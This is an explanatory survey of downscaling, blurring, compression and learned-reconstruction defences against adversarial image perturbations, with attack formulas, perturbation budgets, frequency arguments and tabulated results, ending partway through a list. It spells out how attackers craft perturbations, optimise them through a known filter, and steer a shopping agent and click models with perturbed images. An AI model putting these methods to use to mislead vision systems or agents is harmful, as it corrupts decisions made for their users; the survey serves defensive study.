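# Downscaling and resolution filtering of images against adversarial perturbations

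## Adversarial perturbations, image resolution and filtering

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed and added to an image to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. People usually don't notice the change. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the idea to 2004, when researchers got altered e-mails past spam filters. The term "adversarial example" dates from about 2014, when work on deep neural networks, the layered models used in modern image recognition, showed how small the change could be.

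Shrinking an attacked image, blurring it or otherwise removing its fine detail often restores the model's correct answer. Researchers have therefore proposed downscaling as a defence, though they disagree about how much protection it gives. They also use it to study what perturbations consist of. Downscaling here means replacing an image with one that has fewer pixels, whether or not it is enlarged again afterwards.

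Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, showed a photograph of a tabby cat with a perturbation that led Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, to label it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 brought the label "tabby cat" back. Shrinking can also restore the correct label. Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations*, took 1,000 photographs that the classifier ResNet-18 labelled correctly, attacked them, and kept the 484 on which the attack worked. When they shrank those 484 to 85% of their side length, the classifier mislabelled only 60. At 75% it mislabelled 102, presumably because the stronger shrinking had begun to destroy information the classifier needed. Shrinking also made the classifier mislabel some of the 1,000 unattacked photographs, 44 at 85% and 93 at 75%.

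Shrinking and re-enlarging images worked much less well in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested a shopping agent, a model that looks at a web page and picks a product. Perturbed product photos steered it to the wrong item on 37 of 60 pages. When the researchers shrank each photo by half, compressed it as a JPEG and enlarged it again, the attack still worked on 31. These perturbations were larger than usual, and their makers had optimised them to survive rescaling and compression.

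Shrinking images is attractive as a defence because an operator can add the step in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. It can also serve as a measuring tool, since attacked and clean images react differently. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) reports that one unit of downward scaling shifted the classifier's confidence by an average of 31.41% for attacked images and 1.36% for clean ones. But the protection may be illusory if the perturbation failed only because nobody had prepared it for resizing. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels a side was enough to stop many perturbations made on one model from fooling another. Because enlarging discards no pixels and smooths the image only slightly, if at all, much of the effect probably comes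 from misalignment, with each value of the perturbation landing slightly off the spot for which the attacker computed it. Misalignment could also explain why a classifier recovers after an attacked image is shrunk, so the recovery alone does not prove that shrinking filtered anything out.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

A classifier assigns an image a probability for each possible class. It is trained using a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the desired label a high probability. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels.

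The standard method is projected gradient descent. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, sets it out for an attacker who wants the model to output a chosen wrong label ŷ. The attack starts from the original image x and repeats two operations on the working copy x̂:

x̂ ← x̂ + α · ∇ log P(ŷ | x̂)

x̂ ← clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε)

In the first line, P(ŷ | x̂) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and α sets the step size. This step changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that makes the wrong label more probable. The second line is the projection, which moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

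In his own run, Athalye altered a picture of a cat so that the model classified it as "guacamole", with ε set to 2/255. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of "guacamole", was 4.19 after 10 steps, 0.58 after 20 and 0.03 after 30, corresponding to probabilities of about 1.5%, 56% and 97%. After 100 steps the probability was 99%, and the picture looked unchanged. The attack stopped working when he rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees.

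An attacker who will accept any wrong label can instead raise the loss for the correct one. The oldest fast version takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ), where ℓ is that loss. The sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so practically every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. Stronger versions repeat smaller steps of this kind.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a change. The clipping step above enforces an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the change to any single value. A colour pixel in an ordinary image file has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so budgets appear as fractions of 255. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a budget of 8/255 as standard. This budget lets an attacker change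 each value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so a pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) may end up anywhere between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208). The attacker may change every pixel at once, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The attacker can trade a large change in one place against small changes elsewhere. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could shift a single value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, moving each by a third of one level out of 255. On a 32 × 32 image, the same budget spread evenly allows 2.3 levels per value. An ℓ2 budget therefore means little without the image size, which comparisons across resolutions have to take into account.

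### How an image loses pixels

The downscaling factor k is the ratio of the old side length to the new one. Downscaling from 224 to 56 pixels per side gives k = 4, so each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. Software computes each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the source image, and the common methods differ in the window's width and the weights they use.

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the source pixel closest to the sampling point. Bilinear scaling averages nearby pixels with weights that fall linearly with distance, while bicubic scaling uses a smooth cubic curve over a wider window. Area averaging, which Pillow's *Concepts* page lists as "box", takes the mean of the block of source pixels that each output pixel covers.

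Imaging libraries implement bilinear and bicubic scaling differently. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, read the source code of three libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window width fixed regardless of how much the image was shrunk, while Pillow widened the window in proportion to k. For k = 4, these widths imply the following counts.

| Method | Source pixels per new pixel, OpenCV and TensorFlow | Source pixels per new pixel, Pillow |
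|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 4 | up to 64 |
| Bicubic | 16 | up to 256 |
| Area averaging | 16 | 16 |

Downscaling by a factor of k with a window w pixels wide uses at most a fraction (w/k)² of the source pixels. At k = 4, nearest-neighbour scaling therefore uses one pixel in 16, and fixed-width bilinear scaling uses one in four. The attacker's changes to the unused pixels disappear, but changes to the others can pass through at full strength. An attacker who knows the method can hide a second picture in those few pixels. Two experiments that both report "bilinear downscaling by 4" may thus have applied quite different operations to the perturbation.

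### Spatial frequency and low-pass filtering

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. The low frequencies contain broad shapes and gradual shading, such as that of a clear sky, while the high frequencies contain fine detail, such as the weave of a jacket.

The number of pixels in an image limits the detail it can hold. A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so a row of 224 pixels can carry at most 112 cycles and a row of 56 at most 28. This maximum is called the Nyquist limit. When an image shrinks from 224 to 56 pixels per row, it can no longer represent frequencies between 28 and 112 cycles. A low-pass filter, which keeps low frequencies and removes high ones, can take out these frequencies before the image is resampled. Without enough filtering,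 the fine detail reappears in the small image as false coarse structure, which is called aliasing.

Suppose the attacker adds 8 levels to every even column of pixels and subtracts 8 from every odd one, creating the finest vertical stripes the image can hold. Area averaging with k = 2 removes this perturbation completely, because +8 and −8 average to zero in every block. Nearest-neighbour scaling with k = 2 keeps the same column from every pair. If it keeps the even ones, the whole small image is 8 levels brighter, so the highest frequency has become the lowest. Enlarging the image afterwards undoes neither result, because interpolation cannot restore detail that the small image no longer holds. Blurring at full size, by contrast, can filter an image without changing its pixel count.

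Real perturbations are less regular than stripes. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that perturbations built from sign steps are close to white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies. An ideal low-pass shrink by k keeps a fraction 1/k of the frequency range in each direction, and hence about 1/k² of the energy of such noise. Averaging gives the same result, since the mean of k² independent values has 1/k² of their variance. At k = 4, a sixteenth of the energy remains. The typical change per pixel is proportional to the square root of the energy, so it drops to a quarter. In their tests on two-megapixel photographs, a perturbation meant to disrupt AI image editors changed the edited picture by 0.157 on a scale of perceptual difference without resizing, by 0.077 at k = 2 and by 0.044 at k = 3, which is close to the predicted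 fall of 1/k.

All this holds for perturbations that resemble noise, but a perturbation can stay within the budget without resembling noise. For example, adding 8 levels to the left half of an image and subtracting 8 from the right half respects the 8/255 limit. Any filter that leaves the object recognisable will leave this change almost intact. Only experiments can show whether such a smooth change can fool a classifier as well as a noisy one.

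### What the attacker knows, and which accuracy is at stake

Placing a filter g in front of a classifier h gives the combined system h(g(x)). In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested such systems against an attacker who has the classifier's architecture and parameters but does not know that there is a filter. This unaware attacker computes the perturbation on h alone. Many papers call this attacker "grey-box", and *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses "oblivious". An adaptive attacker also knows the filter and optimises the perturbation on h(g(x)).

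A filter can seem much more effective than it is when tested only against attacks that don't account for it. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study, PRAC, in which attacks on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL succeeded 93.3% of the time. JPEG compression, which discards much of an image's fine detail, cut that to 21.6%. When the attackers included the compression in their optimisation, their success rate rose to 53.3%.

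A weak adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. One cause is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the direction in which the attacker should change the pixels, although a successful perturbation exists. Another is poor attack design. *Dithering Defense* tests a defence that reduces each colour to a few levels and then blurs the result. The plain attack left an undefended model with 0.39% accuracy, but an attack that simulated the colour reduction at every step left the same model with 91.61%. The model was unchanged, so the added step had weakened the attack.

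Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a system gets right, and a defence's loss of clean accuracy is the amount by which it lowers that share. Robust accuracy is the share the system gets right under attack, for a stated budget and attacker. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it. Nguyen and colleagues recovered 382 of 484 photographs at 75% scale. That figure is a share of attacks that had already succeeded, so it is neither a clean nor a robust accuracy, and the attackers had not planned for shrinking.

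How much a defence lowers accuracy on clean images depends heavily on what the images contain, because downscaling can make small lettering unreadable while leaving larger objects recognisable. Lin and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. On questions about text in clean photographs, it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the images' original resolution and by 35.7 points when they first resized each image to 256 × 256 pixels.

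### Three positions

Some researchers hold that filtering removes the attack and leaves the object. Guo and colleagues (2017) provided early support by averaging a classifier's answers over cropped and rescaled copies of each image. This gave the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images when the attacker didn't know about the defence, compared with an expected maximum of 76%. Others reply that a filter protects little once the attacker knows about it. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found that an ordinary perturbation worked only at the original zoom, while one optimised over random zooms worked across the whole range from 1 to 5. Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose that a model should use several resolutions at once, and they train classifiers on stacks of the same picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. The disagreement depends on where perturbations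 lie in the frequency spectrum and whether attackers can move them to frequencies that the filter has to keep. It also depends on which images can no longer be classified once they lose detail, whether low-resolution classifiers are harder to attack, and how much robust accuracy remains when a competent attacker optimises through the whole system.

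## The case that downscaling removes the attack and keeps the object

Most of a photograph's energy is in broad shapes and gradual shading, while most of the energy of pixel-level noise is in the finest detail. Shrinking the image discards that detail, so it should remove most of the noise and little of the photograph.

### What averaging does to noise

Take a 224 × 224 image in which an attacker has moved every value by 8 levels out of 255, up or down, with directions as random as coin tosses. Area averaging with k = 4 replaces each block of 16 pixels with its mean. If h of the 16 changes go up and the rest go down, the mean moves by

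(8h − 8(16 − h)) / 16 = h − 8 levels.

The increases and decreases mostly cancel in each block's mean. The standard deviation of the mean is 2 levels, a quarter of the original 8. About 79% of the block means move by 2 levels or less, and one in five doesn't move at all. A block mean moves by the full 8 levels only when all 16 changes have the same sign, which happens in one block in 32,768. The shrunken colour image has just 9,408 values, so three in four such images would contain no change that large.

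### What a photograph keeps

In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) analysed six photographs of scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. In all six, the amplitude of the component waves fell roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Power is the square of amplitude, so it fell roughly as 1/f². White noise has the same power at every frequency.

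The difference shows when one adds up the power octave by octave, an octave being a doubling of frequency. In a two-dimensional image, waves of frequency r can run in any direction, and their number grows in proportion to r. The energy between f and 2f is therefore, with c a constant:

photograph: ∫ (c/r²) · 2πr dr = 2πc · ln 2

white noise: ∫ c · 2πr dr = 3πc · f²

For the photograph, f cancels, so every octave holds the same energy, while each octave of the noise holds four times as much energy as the one below it.

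A row of 224 pixels can carry 1 to 112 cycles, a range of about 6.8 octaves. Shrinking the image to 56 pixels across removes the top two. The photograph keeps 4.8 of the 6.8 octaves, or about 70% of its variance. The noise keeps only a sixteenth of its variance, because the two octaves removed are the ones where it has the most. The ratio of image variance to noise variance therefore rises about elevenfold.

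Six photographs are a small sample, and Field expected exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, repeated the measurement on STL-10, a set of small photographs of animals, vehicles and other subjects, and found that power fell faster, at about 1/f³. With that slope, a 224-pixel photograph would keep about 97% of its variance at k = 4. Randono used pictures resized to 96 pixels a side, and smoothing during the resizing may have steepened the slope a little. Even so, the steeper slope strengthens the case for filtering.

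Field's explanation for the 1/f² law also supports the case for downscaling. One would expect this law if the contrast in a scene did not depend on viewing distance. Shrinking a photograph is much like stepping back from the scene, and a shrunken photograph still has the statistics of a photograph. A classifier trained on objects at many distances has probably learned from similar images.

This assumes that the perturbation behaves like noise that is independent of the filter. If the 16 changes in a block all have the same sign, their mean is still 8 levels and the filter has not reduced the perturbation. More generally, if the changes in a block have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the share of variance that survives is (1 + 15ρ)/16. A correlation of only 0.2 raises that share from a sixteenth to a quarter, and the typical remaining change from 2 levels to 4.

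An attacker who computes the perturbation only on the full-size classifier has no reason to align its signs within blocks. In the 2026 tests on AI image editors, the effect of a perturbation fell almost in proportion to 1/k, as expected for uncorrelated noise. But a remainder of 2 levels can still do harm, since Athalye got a cat classified as "guacamole" with a budget of 2/255. The argument therefore also assumes that the remainder is too poorly directed to change the label. Supporters expect this because the remainder is only the coarse part of a perturbation that the attacker optimised as a whole.

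A photograph can keep 70% of its variance and still lose the few details that separate one dog breed from another, so retained variance is not a measure of recognisability. Experiments are needed to determine how much a filter reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Blur, rounding and compression, 2014 to 2018

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) reports an early experiment with blur. Gu and Rigazio attacked four small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels a side, until the networks misread practically every digit. Blurring the attacked digits with a blur 11 pixels wide lowered a convolutional network's error rate from 100% to 43.8%. The same blur raised its error rate on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

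A simpler network without such filters did best with a narrower blur. A 5-pixel blur cut its error rate on attacked digits from 99.9% to 43.5%. With an 11-pixel blur, the rate was 62.8%, and the network also misclassified 11.3% of clean digits. The wider blur evidently did more to damage the digits than to remove the attack.

Gu and Rigazio inferred that adversarial noise lies mostly at high frequencies, but their evidence is indirect because they measured errors, not the spectrum of the perturbations. Handwritten digits are unusually easy to recognise from coarse shape, yet more than four in ten attacked digits were still misclassified.

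The attacker in the blur test did not know about the blur. Gu and Rigazio also trained a neural network, an autoencoder, to turn attacked digits back into the originals, and it repaired at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together, new perturbations succeeded that were, on average, about half the size of those that had fooled the classifier alone. They warned that an attacker can compute gradients through any pre-processing step, including blur.

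In *Combatting Adversarial Examples With Discretization of Pixels*, the GitHub user avmaharaj discarded intensity levels instead of resolution, allowing each pixel only 16 intensities. Several networks, including the large GoogLeNet, lost no significant accuracy on clean images. avmaharaj describes this as reducing the dimensionality of the input, although the number of pixels stayed the same.

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) reduced dimensionality more literally, with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most and drops the others. For photographs, this is close to low-pass filtering. Randono found that the waves that make up a photograph vary almost independently of one another and that the low-frequency ones vary most, so the leading principal components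 of a large photograph collection should be roughly its lowest frequencies.

In 2016, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy studied using JPEG compression to remove perturbations. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of cosine waves, divides each wave's amplitude by a constant and rounds the result. Many weak high-frequency waves round to zero. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares JPEG with its successor JPEG2000, which uses wavelets, short waves confined to one part of the image. Both formats raised accuracy on images attacked with one-step and multi-step gradient methods, and JPEG2000 did better at high compression.

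The broadest comparison of these years is *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* by Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018). They tested six filters in front of Inception-v3, without retraining it, on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. One of the filters, a wavelet approximation, is effectively downscaling with k = 2, since it keeps a quarter of the pixels and then enlarges the result with bicubic interpolation. On clean images, Inception-v3 scored as follows.

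| Filter | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6 |
| Soft-thresholding (shrinks all wavelet coefficients and zeroes the small ones) | 91.1 |
| Wavelet approximation, k = 2 | 90.1 |
| JPEG at quality 23 | 88.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5 |
| PCA on the whole image | 79.6 |
| PCA on small patches | 73.0 |

An image can keep most of its variance and still become harder to recognise. The low-pass filter kept frequencies up to 65 cycles, while the 299-pixel-wide images that Inception-v3 takes can carry about 149. By the octave argument, a photograph filtered this way keeps over 80% of its variance, yet accuracy fell by 10 points. The ripples that the filter's sharp cut-off leaves beside edges may have caused some of the loss.

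Shaham and colleagues tested filters against three attackers. Against the first, who did not know about the defense, JPEG compression restored accuracy at least as well as the other filters in most cases. Soft-thresholding and patchwise PCA did better than JPEG only against large one-step perturbations.

The second attacker had no access to the target network, Inception-v4, and reused perturbations computed on Inception-v3. Small perturbations did little damage, so the filters had little to repair. When the perturbations were larger, JPEG and soft-thresholding helped against some of the attacks, but the low-pass filter and PCA helped against none.

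The third attacker knew the filter. For this case, Shaham and colleagues devised a "filtered gradient attack", which passes the gradient through the same filter before taking its sign, so that the perturbation consists mainly of components the filter lets through. JPEG again performed best, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack took only one step.

### Guo and colleagues' five transformations

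The 2017 study of input transformations by Guo and colleagues is the most developed early statement of the position. They wanted a transformation that removes the perturbation, keeps enough information for classification and still works when the attacker knows something about the defence. They tried five:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to 224 × 224 and averages the classifier's answers.
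- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 permitted levels.
- JPEG compression runs at quality 75, much milder than the setting of 23 that Shaham and colleagues chose.
- Total variation minimisation discards half the pixel values at random and builds the smoothest image consistent with the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels, choosing for each spot a similar patch from a library of a million taken from clean images.

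None of the five transformations shrinks the image. Cropping and rescaling enlarges it two and a half times, which displaces and stretches the perturbation, and most of the benefit may come from averaging 30 predictions. The study supports the general claim that a transformation can undo an attack while keeping the object, but it is weaker evidence about downscaling in particular.

Some of the five, such as rounding, have little to do with averaging. With 8 permitted levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart on the 255-point scale. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 moves the rounded value to the next level about 22% of the time, which turns the change of 8 into one of about 36. Rounding removes the other changes, so the average change stays at 8, but the energy of the perturbation rises more than fourfold.

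Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard classifier, using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Two of their four attacks were the single-step method and its repeated version. The other two were DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small Euclidean change that alters the label. Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation's size as its Euclidean length divided by the image's.

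In the first experiment, the classifier was unchanged and the attacker did not know about the defence. The classifier correctly labelled 30 to 40% of attacked images after total variation minimisation or quilting, compared with 40 to 60% after cropping and rescaling. One reason for the gap is that ResNet-50 had been trained on random crops but not on quilted images.

They therefore trained new copies of ResNet-50 on transformed images and tested them on the perturbations computed for the original network. Accuracy rose sharply with every transformation. But this attacker had access to neither the transformation nor the retrained network. To separate the two effects, the researchers next gave the attacker the retrained network but not the transformation. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the perturbation's length was about 6% of the image's.

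| Attack | Quilting, attacker has the original network | Quilting, attacker has the retrained network | Cropping, attacker has the retrained network | Total variation, attacker has the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 69.7 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Single step | 65.5 | 39.6 | 49.5 | 31.4 |
| Repeated steps | 65.6 | 33.2 | 43.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepFool | 65.2 | 34.5 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.1 | 30.5 | 41.1 | 48.4 |

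With quilting, attacks computed on the old network lowered accuracy by only 5 or 6 points, while attacks computed on the retrained network lowered it by 30 to 39. Much of the apparent benefit of retraining therefore came from the attacker not having the new network. The remaining protection is still considerable, since almost every attack succeeds against the network when it has no defence. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did badly when the attacker had the retrained network, though JPEG's result may be partly due to its mild quality setting.

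Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on attacked images. That network classified 69.2% of images correctly against the single-step attack used in its training, but only 1.8% against DeepFool. A combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting reached 51.5% against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their defences in one respect, because the attackers did not know the whole defence.

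They expected quilting and total variation minimisation to hold up best against better-informed attackers, because both make random choices and neither gives the attacker a usable gradient. They thought median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, would probably be weak, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. By that standard, plain downscaling is even weaker, because it is a fixed weighted average with an exact and simple gradient. Attackers later found ways around quilting and total variation minimisation as well.

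### Resampling and learned reconstruction

Later work treats an image as a set of samples from a continuous scene. *IRAD* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a person can look at an object twice from slightly different positions. The object stays the same, but a perturbation computed for one grid of pixels should not survive the second look. Resampling imitates the second look by reconstructing a continuous image from the pixels and sampling it at shifted points.

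Their simplest tests come close to isolating the effect of averaging. They attacked the classifier WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacker did not know about the resampling. Without resampling, accuracy on attacked images was zero. Shifting every sampling point by 1.5 pixels in both directions and copying the nearest pixel raised it to 0.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.7%. The same shift with bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, raised accuracy on attacked images to 42.3% and lowered clean accuracy to 85.2%.

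The two versions move the picture by almost the same distance. But at a point half a pixel off the grid in both directions, bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, which would cut independent noise of 8 levels to 4. The protection in this test therefore came almost entirely from smoothing, not from moving the image relative to the classifier. Misalignment may still matter in rescaling, which also stretches the perturbation, unlike a uniform shift. Shifting each pixel by its own random amount and copying the nearest one, without any averaging, brought accuracy under attack to 26.3%, but the scrambling cut clean accuracy to 56.5%.

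To avoid that trade-off, recent defences learn to reconstruct the image. In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) argue that attacked images lie just outside the set of natural images and that working on small patches is enough to move them back. Their system computes 64 features for every pixel. A second small network then uses the features from a 3 × 3 pixel neighbourhood to predict the clean colour at any requested point, including points between pixels, so the output can be any size. The system learned from 50,000 pairs of attacked and clean images, and the classifier behind it needed no retraining.

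DISCO kept 85.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255 when the attacker was unaware of the defense, compared with 89.3% on clean images. The best network trained on attacked images reached 66.6% under AutoAttack. The two results are not directly comparable, because the attacks on that network used its own gradients, while the attacks on DISCO used only those of the unprotected classifier behind it.

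Ho and Vasconcelos also tested DISCO against an adaptive attacker using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This method runs the image forwards through the defence but computes the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. DISCO's accuracy fell to 47.2%. Running the image through five copies of DISCO in a row raised it to 57.8%, while the earlier defences in the comparison stayed below 1%.

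IRAD adds a network that chooses a separate shift for every pixel. Against attackers unaware of the defence, it did slightly better than DISCO, with 89.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.6% on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 4/255. It lowered clean accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by under 5 on ImageNet, so it removed nearly all of the attack's effect and kept nearly all the objects recognisable.

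It is less clear how much of that is due to resampling. Cao and colleagues trained the reconstruction network on several tasks. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% when the network learned to enlarge low-resolution images, 24.4% when it learned to remove random noise, and 76.7% when it learned to remove adversarial perturbations. In another test, a version trained on perturbations reached 84.6% without shifting pixels and 89.7% with the learned shifts. DISCO and IRAD seem to work mainly because they have learned what perturbations look like, with the change of sampling points adding a little, so their success only modestly supports the claim that losing resolution removes the attack.

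Cao and colleagues also compared several defences on CIFAR-10 against an attacker unaware of the defence and against one using BPDA. They tested DISCO and IRAD against a third attacker, who ran AutoAttack on the defence and classifier as a single system. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean images | Unaware attacker | BPDA | AutoAttack on the whole system |
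|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0 | 0.02 | – |
| Bit-depth reduction | 92.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Median filter | 79.7 | 42.5 | 25.1 | not tested |
| JPEG | 83.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 | not tested |
| DISCO | 89.3 | 85.6 | 22.6 | 0 |
| IRAD | 91.7 | 89.7 | 74.3 | 0 |

The first two columns of results match what supporters of filtering would predict. Median filtering and JPEG, which smooth or discard fine detail, recover about half the accuracy lost to the attack but lower accuracy on clean images by 11 to 15 points. Rounding recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. DISCO's 22.6% under BPDA is well below the 47.2% its inventors measured with another classifier, and on ImageNet it fell to 0.3%.

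IRAD kept 74.3% accuracy against a BPDA attacker who knew the defence, but a stronger attacker with the same knowledge reduced its accuracy to zero. BPDA assumes, when computing gradients, that the defence leaves the image unchanged. That is a poor approximation for a system that rebuilds every pixel, so the BPDA attacker was following the wrong gradient.

One combination remained mostly accurate under the attack on the whole system. Cao and colleagues first passed each image through a diffusion model, a generative model that adds random noise and then removes it step by step, and gave the output to IRAD. With 20 steps, accuracy was 8.0% for the diffusion model alone and 74.1% for the two together. The random noise changes with each run and makes the attacker's gradient unreliable, so an attack that averaged over many runs might lower the 74.1%.

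## The case that a known filter gives little protection

A filter g followed by a classifier h maps images to labels, so the combined system h(g(x)) is itself a classifier. An attacker who knows the filter can therefore compute perturbations for the combined system in the usual way. The filter helps against such an attacker only if h(g(x)) is harder to fool than h alone. AutoAttack reduced DISCO and IRAD to zero accuracy by treating the defence and the classifier as a single system.

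Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a blur that replaces each pixel with the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The blur amounts to one more convolutional layer at the front of the network, since convolutional layers also compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods. When the attacker did not know about the blur, it stopped 80% of the attacked images from fooling the network. Perturbations designed to fool the network with high confidence survived the blur, but only when they were three times as large. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the blur and the network together, and the successful perturbations were on average no larger than those for the network without the blur.

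Researchers who test filters now often acknowledge this limit. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong click succeeded less than 5% of the time after a light blur or JPEG compression. The researchers warn that this result does not establish robustness, because they did not optimise the attack through the blur or the compression.

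### What averaging does to the budget

Random changes of 8 levels shrink to about 2 when a filter averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, but an attacker who knows about the averaging need not make random changes. Suppose the filter replaces every block of k × k pixels by its mean. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the pixels in one block, the mean changes by

u = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ²) / k²,

where the sum runs over all k² pixels.

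Under an ℓ∞ budget, every δ lies between −ε and ε, and so does their mean, so averaging cannot make the perturbation larger than ε. It need not make the perturbation smaller either, because an attacker can move a block's mean by u by adding u to every pixel in the block, and no pixel has to move by more than the mean does. By changing the full-size image within the budget, the attacker can therefore produce exactly the changes to the small image that stay within ε per value. Guo and colleagues (2026) proved both the upper limit and this exact match in their study of AI image editors. The upper limit covers any resize whose weights are non-negative and add up to one, while the exact match holds for block averaging with a whole-number k.

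With k = 4 and a budget of 8/255, moving each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random typically changes the averaged values by 2 levels. A block-constant perturbation, which moves all 16 pixels of a block by 8 levels in the same direction, changes the average by the full 8 levels. The filter reduces a 224 × 224 colour image to 9,408 values, and the attacker can choose the change to each of them separately.

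At 8/255, a system that averages images down to 56 pixels a side and then classifies them therefore has the same robust accuracy as its low-resolution classifier alone. Any enlargement of the small image before classification counts as part of that classifier. The averaging step contributes nothing, so any gain has to come from the low-resolution classifier being more robust than the full-size one, and only experiments can show whether it is.

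Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255, which creates a small exception. If half the values in a block are 255 and half are 205, the mean is 230. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 could raise this mean to 238 when working on the small image. At full size only the darker half can rise, so the mean reaches only 234. This restricts the attacker only in blocks that mix fully black or fully white pixels with others, and only in one direction.

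The calculation is different for an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The smallest change that moves a block's mean by u again moves all k² pixels by u, so its length is k·|u|. Across all blocks, producing a given perturbation on the small image therefore requires a full-size perturbation at least k times as long. With k = 4, a full-size budget of 0.5 allows a perturbation of at most 0.125 on the small image.

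This is less of a gain for the defender than it looks, because the small image also has 16 times fewer values. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.125 changes each value of a 56 × 56 image by a third of a level, just as 0.5 does at full size. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for enlarged images. Suppose handwritten digits are enlarged by copying every pixel into a b × b square. If a budget of ε is enough to fool every classifier of the original digits with some probability, then b·ε is enough for every classifier of the enlarged ones. An experiment that gives a small and a large image the same ℓ2 budget therefore allows k times as much change per pixel on the small one, which makes low resolution look worse than it is.

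### Resizes that are not plain averages

OpenCV and TensorFlow by default read only a few source pixels for each new one, and for these resizes the ℓ2 result is less favourable to the defender. If the windows do not overlap, moving a small pixel by u costs a length of |u| divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. At k = 4 that gives the following:

- Block averaging has 16 weights of 1/16, and the cost is 4|u|.
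- Fixed-width bilinear scaling has four weights of 1/4, and the cost is 2|u|.
- Nearest-neighbour scaling has a single weight of 1, and the cost is |u|, as if there were no filter.

Under an ℓ∞ budget all three let the full ε through.

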